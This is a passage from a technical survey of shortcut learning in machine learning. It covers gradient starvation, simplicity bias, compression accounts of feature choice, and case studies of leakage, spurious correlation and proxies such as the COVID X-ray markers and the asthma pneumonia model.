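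Dawes credits much of this success to the people who choose and code the features. In one study, loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right 74% of the time on average. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities was 80% accurate. That ratio counts as one feature, but if the table had listed assets and liabilities separately, a model would have had to divide one by the other, which is an interaction, though taking logarithms turns it into a subtraction. The premise is more likely to fail when experts have designed the table's columns than when the inputs are pixels or words, which the model has to combine itself.

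### Predicting crime and life outcomes

COMPAS is commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with only two features, age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. A logistic regression with seven features was right 66.6% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019).

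Dressel and Farid contrasted their two features with the 137 in COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company behind the software, objected that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, and that the study had no independent validation sample. The first objection makes it less surprising that two features matched COMPAS, but it doesn't change the small model's accuracy. In a replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the researchers' own logistic regression 68%.

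Matching COMPAS with only age and convictions does not prove that nothing else matters, because a better model might beat both COMPAS and the two-feature model. More flexible models have not beaten them by much. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that logistic regression predicts reoffending about as well as random forests, which can use any interaction. The review compares studies with different populations and outcomes, so it could miss a modest advantage for either method.

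The Fragile Families Challenge put far more features and methods to the test. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had withheld:

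R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the training average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for every family scores 0. The best of 160 entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries only slightly beat a linear or logistic regression with four features: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method.

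### Could the interactions be hidden?

A defender of the premise can reply that the interactions are real but these comparisons could not detect them. This reply has some merit, because measurement error obscures interactions more than main effects. Suppose the recorded values of A and B are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. If the label is A, the recorded value of A predicts it correctly 80% of the time. If the label is A XOR B, the recorded pair predicts it correctly only when both values are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

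Outcomes may also depend on events that no column records. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why life outcomes are so hard to predict. Interviews like these can uncover missing causes, but they can't show how much a better combination of the existing columns would improve predictions.

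A benchmark can be too narrow as well, like the collection of reviews in which "not" never appeared.

The learning program may also overlook an interaction. Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) observe in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* that most practical programs often dismiss a feature as irrelevant when it matters in combination with others. C4 chooses one feature at a time, so its modest lead over 1R is only weak evidence that the data contain no XOR-like interactions.

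Each explanation predicts something different:

| Why an unrestricted model does no better | What a researcher would then find |
| --- | --- |
| The label has no sizeable interactions | The gap stays closed with more data, better measurements and new sources |
| The sample is too small | The unrestricted model pulls ahead as the training set grows |
| The measurements are poor | A gap opens when researchers measure the same features more accurately |
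| The outcome is mostly unpredictable | Cases with the same values in every column often have different outcomes |
| The benchmark is too narrow | A gap opens on data where rare combinations are common |
| The program misses interactions | It also misses an artificial interaction that researchers add to the labels |

Friedman and Popescu ran the last check on an artificial function, and their program found the interactions they had built in. The Fragile Families teams had only about 2,100 training families for nearly 84 million possible pairs of variables, so their results can't rule out real interactions. The results do show that a developer with those data would have gained little by looking for interactions.

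Holte also asked whether the datasets were too easy. By Holte's count, nine of the 16 came, or very probably came, from problems that arise naturally. Probably only the chess and soybean datasets had features designed to make learning easier, yet those were the two where a single feature did worst. Holte accepted that some real problems are hard, such as predicting a protein's structure from its amino acids.

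### When the interaction is the shortcut

A model that uses an interaction may still have learned a shortcut, as the classifier that memorised pairs of words did. For example, a model might learn to recognise malignant moles from 1,000 photographs taken at two clinics. The North clinic photographs suspicious moles in warm light and harmless ones in cool light, while the South clinic does the reverse. Each clinic's camera also leaves a faint noise pattern that identifies the clinic.

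| Camera | Light | Malignant | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | warm | 225 | 25 |
| North | cool | 25 | 225 |
| South | warm | 25 | 225 |
| South | cool | 225 | 25 |

Of the 500 photographs in warm light, 250 show malignant moles, so the colour of the light alone doesn't predict malignancy, and neither does the camera alone. The two together give the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose the shape of the mole, which is the core feature, gives the right answer 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the lighting.

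The best possible model for these photographs adds the evidence in log-odds. The combination of colour and camera contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in one direction or the other, and shape contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. Because 2.2 is larger than 1.4, the combination of colour and camera always determines the decision, and shape affects only the model's confidence.

Now a third clinic, East, starts using the model. East has the same kind of camera as North, and half its photographs show malignant moles.

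| Photographs | Best model for the training data | Shape only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New ones from North and South | 90% | 80% |
| East, with warm light in every room | 50% | 80% |
| East, with the bulbs arranged as in South | 10% | 80% |

A developer who checked for single-feature dependence would miss this shortcut, because neither colour nor camera is sufficient alone. The model would also meet a requirement that decisions rest on interactions, because its decisions depend only on the interaction between colour and camera. An additive model would have been safer here. Colour and camera have no main effects in these data, so it would have relied on shape, with 80% accuracy at every clinic. Whether a network would learn this shortcut depends partly on how hard the camera pattern is to extract. The same kind of combination can also act as a proxy for something like a patient's ethnicity.

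### Interactions that arise by chance

In small samples, a model can also learn interactions that are pure coincidence. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 20 yes-or-no features, all of them coin flips, and the diagnoses are coin flips too. A given rule, or its reverse, fits at least 16 of the 20 patients with a probability of 1.2%. But there are many more combinations than features:

| Type of rule | Number of rules | Expected number that fit at least 16 patients |
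| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature | 20 | 0.2 |
| XOR of two features | 190 | 2.2 |
| XOR of three features | 1,140 | 13.5 |

Each of these rules will be right half the time on new patients. With 100 patients, the chance of finding any rule that fits 80% of them is below one in 100,000.

Estimating main effects also takes a reasonable amount of data. Dawes reports that regression weights may need 15 or 20 observations per feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights do, which is 150 to 200 observations for ten features. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if the same rule of thumb applied to pairs, a model with all ten features and all 45 pairs would need 825 to 1,100 observations.

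It is still true that a model should use an interaction if the label depends on it. It should therefore account for negation, or for the joint effect of several chess pieces, but it improves by leaving out an interaction between room lighting and camera noise. Holte proposed that a complex rule should justify its complexity by being correspondingly more accurate than a simple one. The developer has to measure that accuracy on data from a new source, because the shortcut would score ten points higher on more photographs from North and South.

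## Why training settles on one feature

In the mole example, the combination of camera and light fits the training photographs better than the mole's shape does, so any method that minimises training error would favour it. But training often settles on a single feature even when several fit the data equally well. Researchers have offered several explanations, which differ on practical questions such as whether more data would help.

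### Gradient starvation

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training algorithm measures the loss on some examples, computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the log-odds the model gives the correct label. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the probability the model gives the wrong label. It is 0.5 when the model gives both labels equal probability and 0.01 when it gives the correct label a probability of 99%.

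The same factor scales the gradient for every feature in an example, so progress on one feature slows learning about the rest:

1. At the start the model is undecided, and every informative feature has a large gradient.
2. The feature that moves the score fastest makes the model confident on the examples that contain it.
3. Those examples now produce almost no gradient.
4. The other features in them nearly stop gaining weight, though they are as informative as before.

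Suppose a linear score uses two features that each always predict the right label, and the first has values three times as large. The first feature's weight gets three times the gradient, and each unit of that weight moves the score three times as far, so the feature's contribution to the score grows nine times as fast. When the model reaches 99% confidence, the total score is 4.6, with 4.14 from the first feature and 0.46 from the second. The second feature alone would give only 61% confidence. Without the first feature, the same amount of training would have given the second a score of 2.2, or 90% confidence.

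Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied features that differ in frequency. One feature appears in every example of a class, another in only a fraction λ of them, and neither appears in the other class. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they proved that if training stops at confidence 1 − δ, the network's confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most

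1 / (1 + exp(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

| Confidence when training stops | Rarer feature in 50% of examples | In 20% | In 10% | In 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

The rarer feature predicts the class perfectly in every column, but a network trained with it in 1% of training examples is little more accurate than chance when the feature appears alone.

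Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network scored 100% on both the training images and test images altered the same way, but only 43.2% on unaltered test images, which is worse than random guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines, but the network had not learned to use them. The researchers attributed this to frequency, since any one of these details appears in fewer pictures than the brightness difference does. But brightness is also much easier to compute than the shape of an ear, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

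*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two classes of points. In one version, no straight line divides the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the points are shifted slightly, which opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passes very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and common remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not restore the curved boundary.

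For a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled, they proved that making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They point out that this starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also holds in the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that might be noise. They borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by following the arrows. Learning the arrows does no harm by itself, but it leaves the network no error from which to learn chess.

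The same pattern appears in photographs of celebrities. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair on 162,000 pictures, of which only 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average, but 40.4% of the time on blond men. Pictures of blond men would correct a rule based on gender, but the training data contained few of them.

### Simple features against complex ones

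Shah and colleagues studied features that differ only in how complicated a rule they need. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. A "linear" feature needs one piece, with positives above it and negatives below. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

In the researchers' main synthetic dataset, one linear feature and 49 five-slab features each predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied exclusively on the linear feature. Randomizing it reduced their AUC to chance, while randomizing all the other features left their scores unchanged. A wide network given one simple feature and 249 complex ones also relied only on the simple one. When the researchers deleted the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones,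 so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

A repeat of the test used images with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their results. The photographs also contained enough information to tell the classes apart, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

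In the most surprising result, networks relied on a simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time, even though each of the complex seven-slab features predicted it perfectly. They still did so after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was 98% to almost 100%, so they had fitted most of the examples whose labels the simple feature did not predict. They apparently memorised these examples, because the fit did not carry over to new data. An imperfect shortcut leaves some gradient for learning other features, but that gradient can drive memorisation instead.

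Mathematical results support the experiments for networks with one hidden layer. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved that if one feature separates the classes linearly with a wide enough margin, a very wide network of this kind learns to use only that feature, no matter how many non-linear features could also separate them. The proof requires the features to be independent within each class and training to converge. They also found that networks trained on two real image datasets depended on a small part of the input's variation, although the rest held enough information to classify well.

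When a simple feature doesn't fully determine the label, networks also learn to use a complex one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network to identify the object in a photograph that was paired with a digit. One digit appeared with cars and cats, and another with trucks and dogs. At test time, any digit could appear with any photograph. The network labelled 99.7% of the images with the first digit "car" or "cat", and 99% of the dogs among them "cat". It had learned a shortcut that combined the two features like a decision tree, using the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. Its accuracy fell to 49%, though it still distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time.

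### Predictivity and availability

The terms "strong", "frequent" and "simple" overlap in describing what gives a feature its advantage. Hermann and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that they could set separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation combines the two.

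Each of their synthetic examples starts from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The researchers multiply each number by a scale factor and a random 100-dimensional direction, then add the two resulting vectors to get the network's input. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of non-linear transformation.

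To measure reliance, they run the trained network on n = 900 probe inputs spread evenly over the possible values of z_s and z_c, and compare its decisions with those of a rule that uses one feature alone:

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(z_sᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ · sign(z_cᵢ)| )

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here ŷ is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. Reliance is +1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. The optimal classifier's reliance is subtracted because some use of the shortcut is correct when the shortcut carries real information.

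With 3,200 training examples and a core feature of 90% predictivity, networks preferred the more available feature when the two were equally predictive. Some still preferred it when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one case. Two further experiments varied the network:

| Shortcut's predictivity | Shortcut's scale relative to the core feature | What the researchers varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
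| 85% | 64 times | Number of layers | Deeper networks had more bias |
| 90% | 32 times | Linear or non-linear units | Non-linear networks had more bias |

So the networks with more capacity for interactions were further from the best use of the two features than the linear models, which can't represent interactions. A developer can't assume that a deep network combines features just because it can. However, the comparison favours linear models, since the optimal classifier for these data is linear. On an XOR task, a linear model would do no better than chance.

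Starvation can also occur in linear models, as the earlier example with a linear score showed. But in that example, both features always predicted the label correctly. If each feature is sometimes wrong, the examples that the larger one gets wrong keep contributing to the gradient, so a linear model that trains for long enough reaches the same best decision rule whatever the scale of its inputs.

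Hermann and colleagues also derived that a simple non-linear network leans towards the feature with the larger product a · μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network should favour the less predictive feature once its scale is more than 1.24 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. Near that threshold, the bias could be too small to notice.

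In images, an object's size acts like a feature's scale. When the label depended on the colours of a circle and a square, an image network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. The researchers then trained networks on photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background often matches the bird. The networks were more sensitive to the background than its predictivity justified. They got better at recognising birds against mismatched backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took the colour out of the background.

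### A compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule is unsure or wrong:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label

A training set's labels can be described by stating a rule and then encoding each label using the rule's prediction. A yes-or-no label takes one bit if the rule gives no information about it, and almost none if the rule is confident and right. The number of bits needed to state the rule is fixed, but the number needed for the labels grows with the dataset. The shortest total description therefore uses a simple rule when the dataset is small and a more accurate one when it is large, even if the accurate rule takes more bits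 to state.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per label to encode, while a robust rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The robust rule needs 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. If the shortcut were less reliable and left 0.55 bits per label, the robust rule would give the shorter description after 1,800 examples.

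In this regime, more data makes a model more robust. Marty and colleagues also describe a second regime, where more data does the opposite. Besides the robust features, an input may contain faint signs of where it came from, and a model that recognises the source can exploit correlations peculiar to that source. Such a rule is complex but predicts the training distribution best. Say that it takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.01 per label:

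| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Source-specific rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 5,036 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 15,000 |

The robust rule is the shortest description of the data only between 3,600 and 100,000 examples. With more examples, a learner that compresses well should switch to the source-specific rule and fail on inputs from a new source. The mole classifier that combines camera and light is a source-specific rule. More photographs from North and South would make training more likely to settle on it, while photographs from many other clinics would reduce this likelihood by lowering its accuracy.

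To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used images of digits with two extra cues, a colour that was easy to learn and a set of small watermarks that a network had to memorise one by one. They estimated the complexity of each rule and predicted the dataset size at which networks should switch features. Across their configurations, the predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. The networks moved from colour to digit as the dataset grew, and in the setting with watermarks they later moved from digit to watermark. These changes were gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

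The theory's agreement with experiment is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers also used trained networks to measure how complex each rule was. They trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the excess loss until the networks had learned the rule. "Simple" therefore means "learnable from few examples by this kind of network", and the theory predicts what networks learn from mixed features based on how fast they learn each feature separately. Developers can still use the theory, because they can make the same measurement. The theory also assumes that competing rules use entirely separate features, which is rare in practice.

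This makes the result with the 95% shortcut less puzzling. The shortcut determined the label for nine examples in ten and gave no information about the rest, so a better rule could save only 0.1 bits per label. A complex rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe would need 100,000 examples to make up the difference, even if a network could learn it from far fewer when it had no shortcut to use. If the shortcut is always right, as brightness was for the cats and dogs, a complex rule saves nothing, and more data of the same kind will not help.

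### The effect of noise in training

Training usually computes the gradient at each step on a small random batch rather than the whole dataset, which makes the steps noisy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that this noise affects which feature the model ends up relying on.

One analysis models each training example as a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. There are two stable outcomes, in which either all examples push towards the shortcut or all push towards the core feature. The network learns the shortcut first. According to this analysis, training on the full dataset at every step therefore stays with the shortcut, while the noise from small batches can move the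 network to the core feature.

Their experiments with coloured digits are consistent with this account. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Because the dominant feature can change during training, a developer who stops early may get a model that relies on a different feature. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, while random noise in the images increased it, even though the noise was unrelated to the label. The proof makes the strong assumption that the network contains separate parts for the two features. Small batches are also not a general cure, since Shah and colleagues varied the batch size and the network still relied on the simple feature.

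### Where in the network shortcuts form

If one layer were responsible for a shortcut, a developer could retrain only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer in four image networks. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and the others on images with a planted shortcut, such as a watermark that matched the label. They then tested these hybrids on clean images to measure how much each block contributed to the extra errors caused by the shortcut.

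Blocks before the final layer encoded most of the shortcut, at a depth that depended on what the shortcut was. One network encoded a watermark mainly in its second and third blocks, while all four networks encoded a link between gender and hair colour mainly in the fifth, just before the final layer. The final layer caused most of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting, the loss of core features that would have worked on clean data. It accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting when nearly all training images contained the shortcut, which means that most of the extra errors disappeared when only the final layer was trained on clean images. The earlier blocks had kept much of the information about the core features, but the final layer did not use it.

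That may not hold when the shortcut is perfect. Du retrained the final layer of the digit-and-photograph network on data in which digits and photographs were paired freely, and accuracy rose from 49% to 68%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%, so the earlier layers had probably lost some of the information in the photographs.

### From synthetic data to large pretrained models

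The clearest results come from artificial data in which one feature predicts the label perfectly, is separate from the others and is very easy to extract. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely, and Du warns that such extreme patterns may be hard to see in practice. Many models in use are also pretrained on a large, varied dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one.

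Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks had this kind of start, with pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These were their error rates on clean test images, after fine-tuning on clean data or on data with the shortcut in 127 of every 128 images:

| Network | Birds, matched background | Ten object classes, watermark | Hair colour, matched gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
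| VGG-11 | 2.5% → 25.3% | 7.2% → 52.4% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% → 18.2% | 4.3% → 25.3% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% → 19.9% | 3.4% → 17.5% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% → 10.9% | 1.9% → 11.6% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

The pretrained networks still used shortcuts, but they were far from relying on them alone. A network that used only the background would misclassify about half of the clean bird pictures, and one that used only the watermark would misclassify about 90% of the objects. The limited reliance could be due to the pretraining, the imperfect shortcut or the richer images, and the experiment doesn't show which.

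Something similar seems to hold for language models. In the rewriting experiment on sentence pairs, RoBERTa, which was trained more thoroughly than BERT, relied on fewer suspicious patterns. But this comparison covers only two models, both small by current standards, and no one has directly tested any of the theories in this section on a large language model.

On the compression account, pretraining could help because a pretrained model already contains much of what a complex rule needs, so the rule takes fewer additional bits to encode. If pretraining cut the robust rule in the earlier example from 1,000 bits to 300, that rule would overtake the shortcut after 800 examples instead of 3,600. Morwani and colleagues caution, however, that fine-tuning may not use all the features a pretrained model has learned. Pretraining could also cut the source-specific rule, for example from 5,000 bits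 to 1,500. That rule would then overtake the robust one after 30,000 examples instead of 100,000, and the model would become less robust sooner.

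## What single-feature dependence can indicate

A developer who finds that a model depends on one feature doesn't yet know whether anything is wrong. Training favours features that predict the label and are easy to extract, and a mark left by a scanner can meet both conditions as well as a cause of the disease. There are four common explanations for the dependence. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which pneumonia patients will die, so that it can decide whom to admit:

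| Explanation | Example of a dominant feature | Separating question | Answer that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage | A code for end-of-life care, entered during the stay | Is the feature known at prediction time? | No |
| Spurious correlation | The style of lettering on the X-ray | Does its link to the label hold across sites and periods? | No |
| Proxy | A history of asthma | Does it stand in for something else? | Yes, for quicker treatment |
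| Legitimate dominant cause | Dangerously low blood oxygen | Would changing it change the outcome? | Yes |

The explanations can overlap. If asthma patients get quicker treatment at one hospital but not at another, asthma is a proxy for quick treatment, and its link to survival is also spurious. Which explanation applies also depends on the task. A code for end-of-life care is leakage in a model used to decide admissions, but a valid input for one used to fill gaps in old death records.

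### Leakage

A lawyer needs a forecast of whether a claim will succeed before the hearing, but researchers mostly have to train these models on published judgments, which judges write after deciding. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this matters for 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal.

The models received a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and had to predict a win, a loss or another outcome. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the result. Two legal experts still read the 1,128 test claims, and at least one expert found language that revealed the outcome in 289 (26%). These claims formed the "leaky" test set, and the rest formed the "clean" one.

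All the standard classifiers did better on the leaky claims except one that used only single words. Much of the leak was in combinations of words, which that model could not use. For example, "claimant failed to" suggests a loss, but "claimant" and "failed" reveal little separately.

The researchers then examined their best interpretable model, a weighted sum over 5,000 three-word phrases (trigrams). They had another language model pick out the phrases that could give away the result, and it flagged 200, or 4%. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages over the three outcomes:

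| Model and data | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, all phrases | 62.27 |
| New model trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Original model, flagged phrases removed from the test texts | 60.85 |
| New model trained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

Two legal experts who had only the same summaries and descriptions scored about 51, so the 200 phrases alone were enough to outscore them. But the original model used the leak without depending on it, since it lost only 1.4 points when these phrases were removed.

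Watson and colleagues conclude that the texts contain useful signal besides the leak. That is plausible, but the list of leaking phrases was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels matched those of a law PhD candidate 67% of the time and those of a law professor 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, and the type of claim is known before any hearing. The list probably also missed some real leaks, which the retrained model could still use.

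Testing on new sites would not expose this kind of leak, because "claimant failed to" goes with a loss at any tribunal in any year. The phrase is missing only when someone uses the model before the judge has written anything. A better check is to train on documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights that did this and found lower performance, though such documents may also lack facts that the court considered later.

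### Spurious correlation

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It combined 112,120 negative images from one American hospital with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. A model could therefore predict the label from any systematic difference between the two sources.

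Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, reports the results as the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. The network scored 0.99 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Spain. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over chance on the Spanish images. Training on the Spanish images instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, did not help, as the score fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the other dataset.

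The researchers edited the images to find out what the network was using. X-rays carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Pasting the marker from a positive image into one negative image raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to 50%. The opposite swap lowered a positive image's log-odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of 99%.

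So the marker had a large effect but did not determine the output in every case. The position of the shoulders also affected the output, and the edges of the image apparently did too. These cues all indicate which collection an image came from, so testing them one at a time could understate how much the network depended on the source, as with the five temperature sensors.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. The drop was as large for simpler networks, and for the original network when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

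A drop in performance at a new site is good evidence of a spurious correlation, but stable performance is weaker evidence that there is none. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both, a network that uses sex as a shortcut will keep some of its accuracy at the new site. Careful data collection prevents some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

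A study of internet traffic put a number on how far a feature shifts between sites. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examined classifiers that identify the app or malware behind encrypted traffic. Such a classifier can't read the contents, so it relies heavily on technical fields such as addresses, packet lengths and timestamps. For each class y, the researchers compared the distribution of a field x in two datasets and averaged the differences over the set of classes C:

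average divergence = (1/|C|) Σ KL(P₁(x | y) ‖ P₂(x | y))

Two datasets contain traffic from the same apps, one from a fast, stable network and the other from a slow network that lost packets. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. Between these datasets, it was 0.06 for packet length but 2.36 for TCP window size, which is the amount of data a device is ready to receive. A classifier that learned to recognise apps by their window size on the fast network would probably fail on the slow one.

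However, a feature can be fragile without being dominant. When the researchers blanked the window size on data from these networks, the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained model, fell only from 94.7% to 92.8%. Blanking the addresses and port numbers lowered its accuracy by 1.4 to 10.3 points across all six datasets they tried. Wang and colleagues class these fields as data leakage because dataset builders often use them to assign the labels. But a deployed classifier still receives the addresses, which mislead it because the link between an address and an app differs between networks.

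Wang and colleagues warn against removing such fields everywhere. The server name that a device sends when it connects can be a valid way to identify an app but is a poor way to identify malware, because malware operators can change it. Even a fixed address may be useful in a factory whose network never changes.

Their search for shortcuts can miss those formed by a combination of fields. It starts by ranking fields by how much each reveals about the label on its own because, they argue, any shortcut must have such an association. In the mole example, neither the light nor the camera was associated with the label on its own, but together they formed the shortcut.

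### Proxies

A 1990s project to predict pneumonia deaths produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern when they trained a newer model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model was a sum of curved main effects and ten pairwise interactions, so they could plot the effect of each of its 46 features.

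The pattern was real because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Asthma was a proxy for that care. Asking about leakage would not have revealed the problem, because asthma was on record before admission. Asking about spurious correlation would not have revealed it either, because the link would hold at any other hospital with the same practice.

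The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with prompt intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients. If the hospital then sends them home because they are "low risk", 20% of them die. Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the same model is suitable for a health insurer, which needs to forecast outcomes under current practice, but must be repaired before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

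The asthma example shows how a proxy arises, although the model used many features and did not depend on asthma alone. The model's treatment of blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, shows that a single column can contain both a proxy and a legitimate signal. The records contain a 0 for patients who weren't tested, and the model predicts a lower risk for them, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Levels between 50 and 200 raise the predicted risk, in line with medical knowledge. If the hospital began to test everyone, the zeros would disappear, but high values would still indicate higher risk.

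Proxies can also stand in for a protected attribute, such as race or gender. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, say that a model uses a proxy if some intermediate result X in its calculation meets two conditions:

- **Association:** X is closely related to the protected attribute Z.
- **Influence:** changing X changes the model's output.

They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1:

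association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

influence = P(the output changes when X takes its value from another random person)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The association is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent.

One of their examples is a bank that lends by postcode. In a simplified version, there are four areas of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely black, and half the people in each want a loan:

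| Who gets an offer | Offers to white and black residents | Intermediate result | Association with race | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
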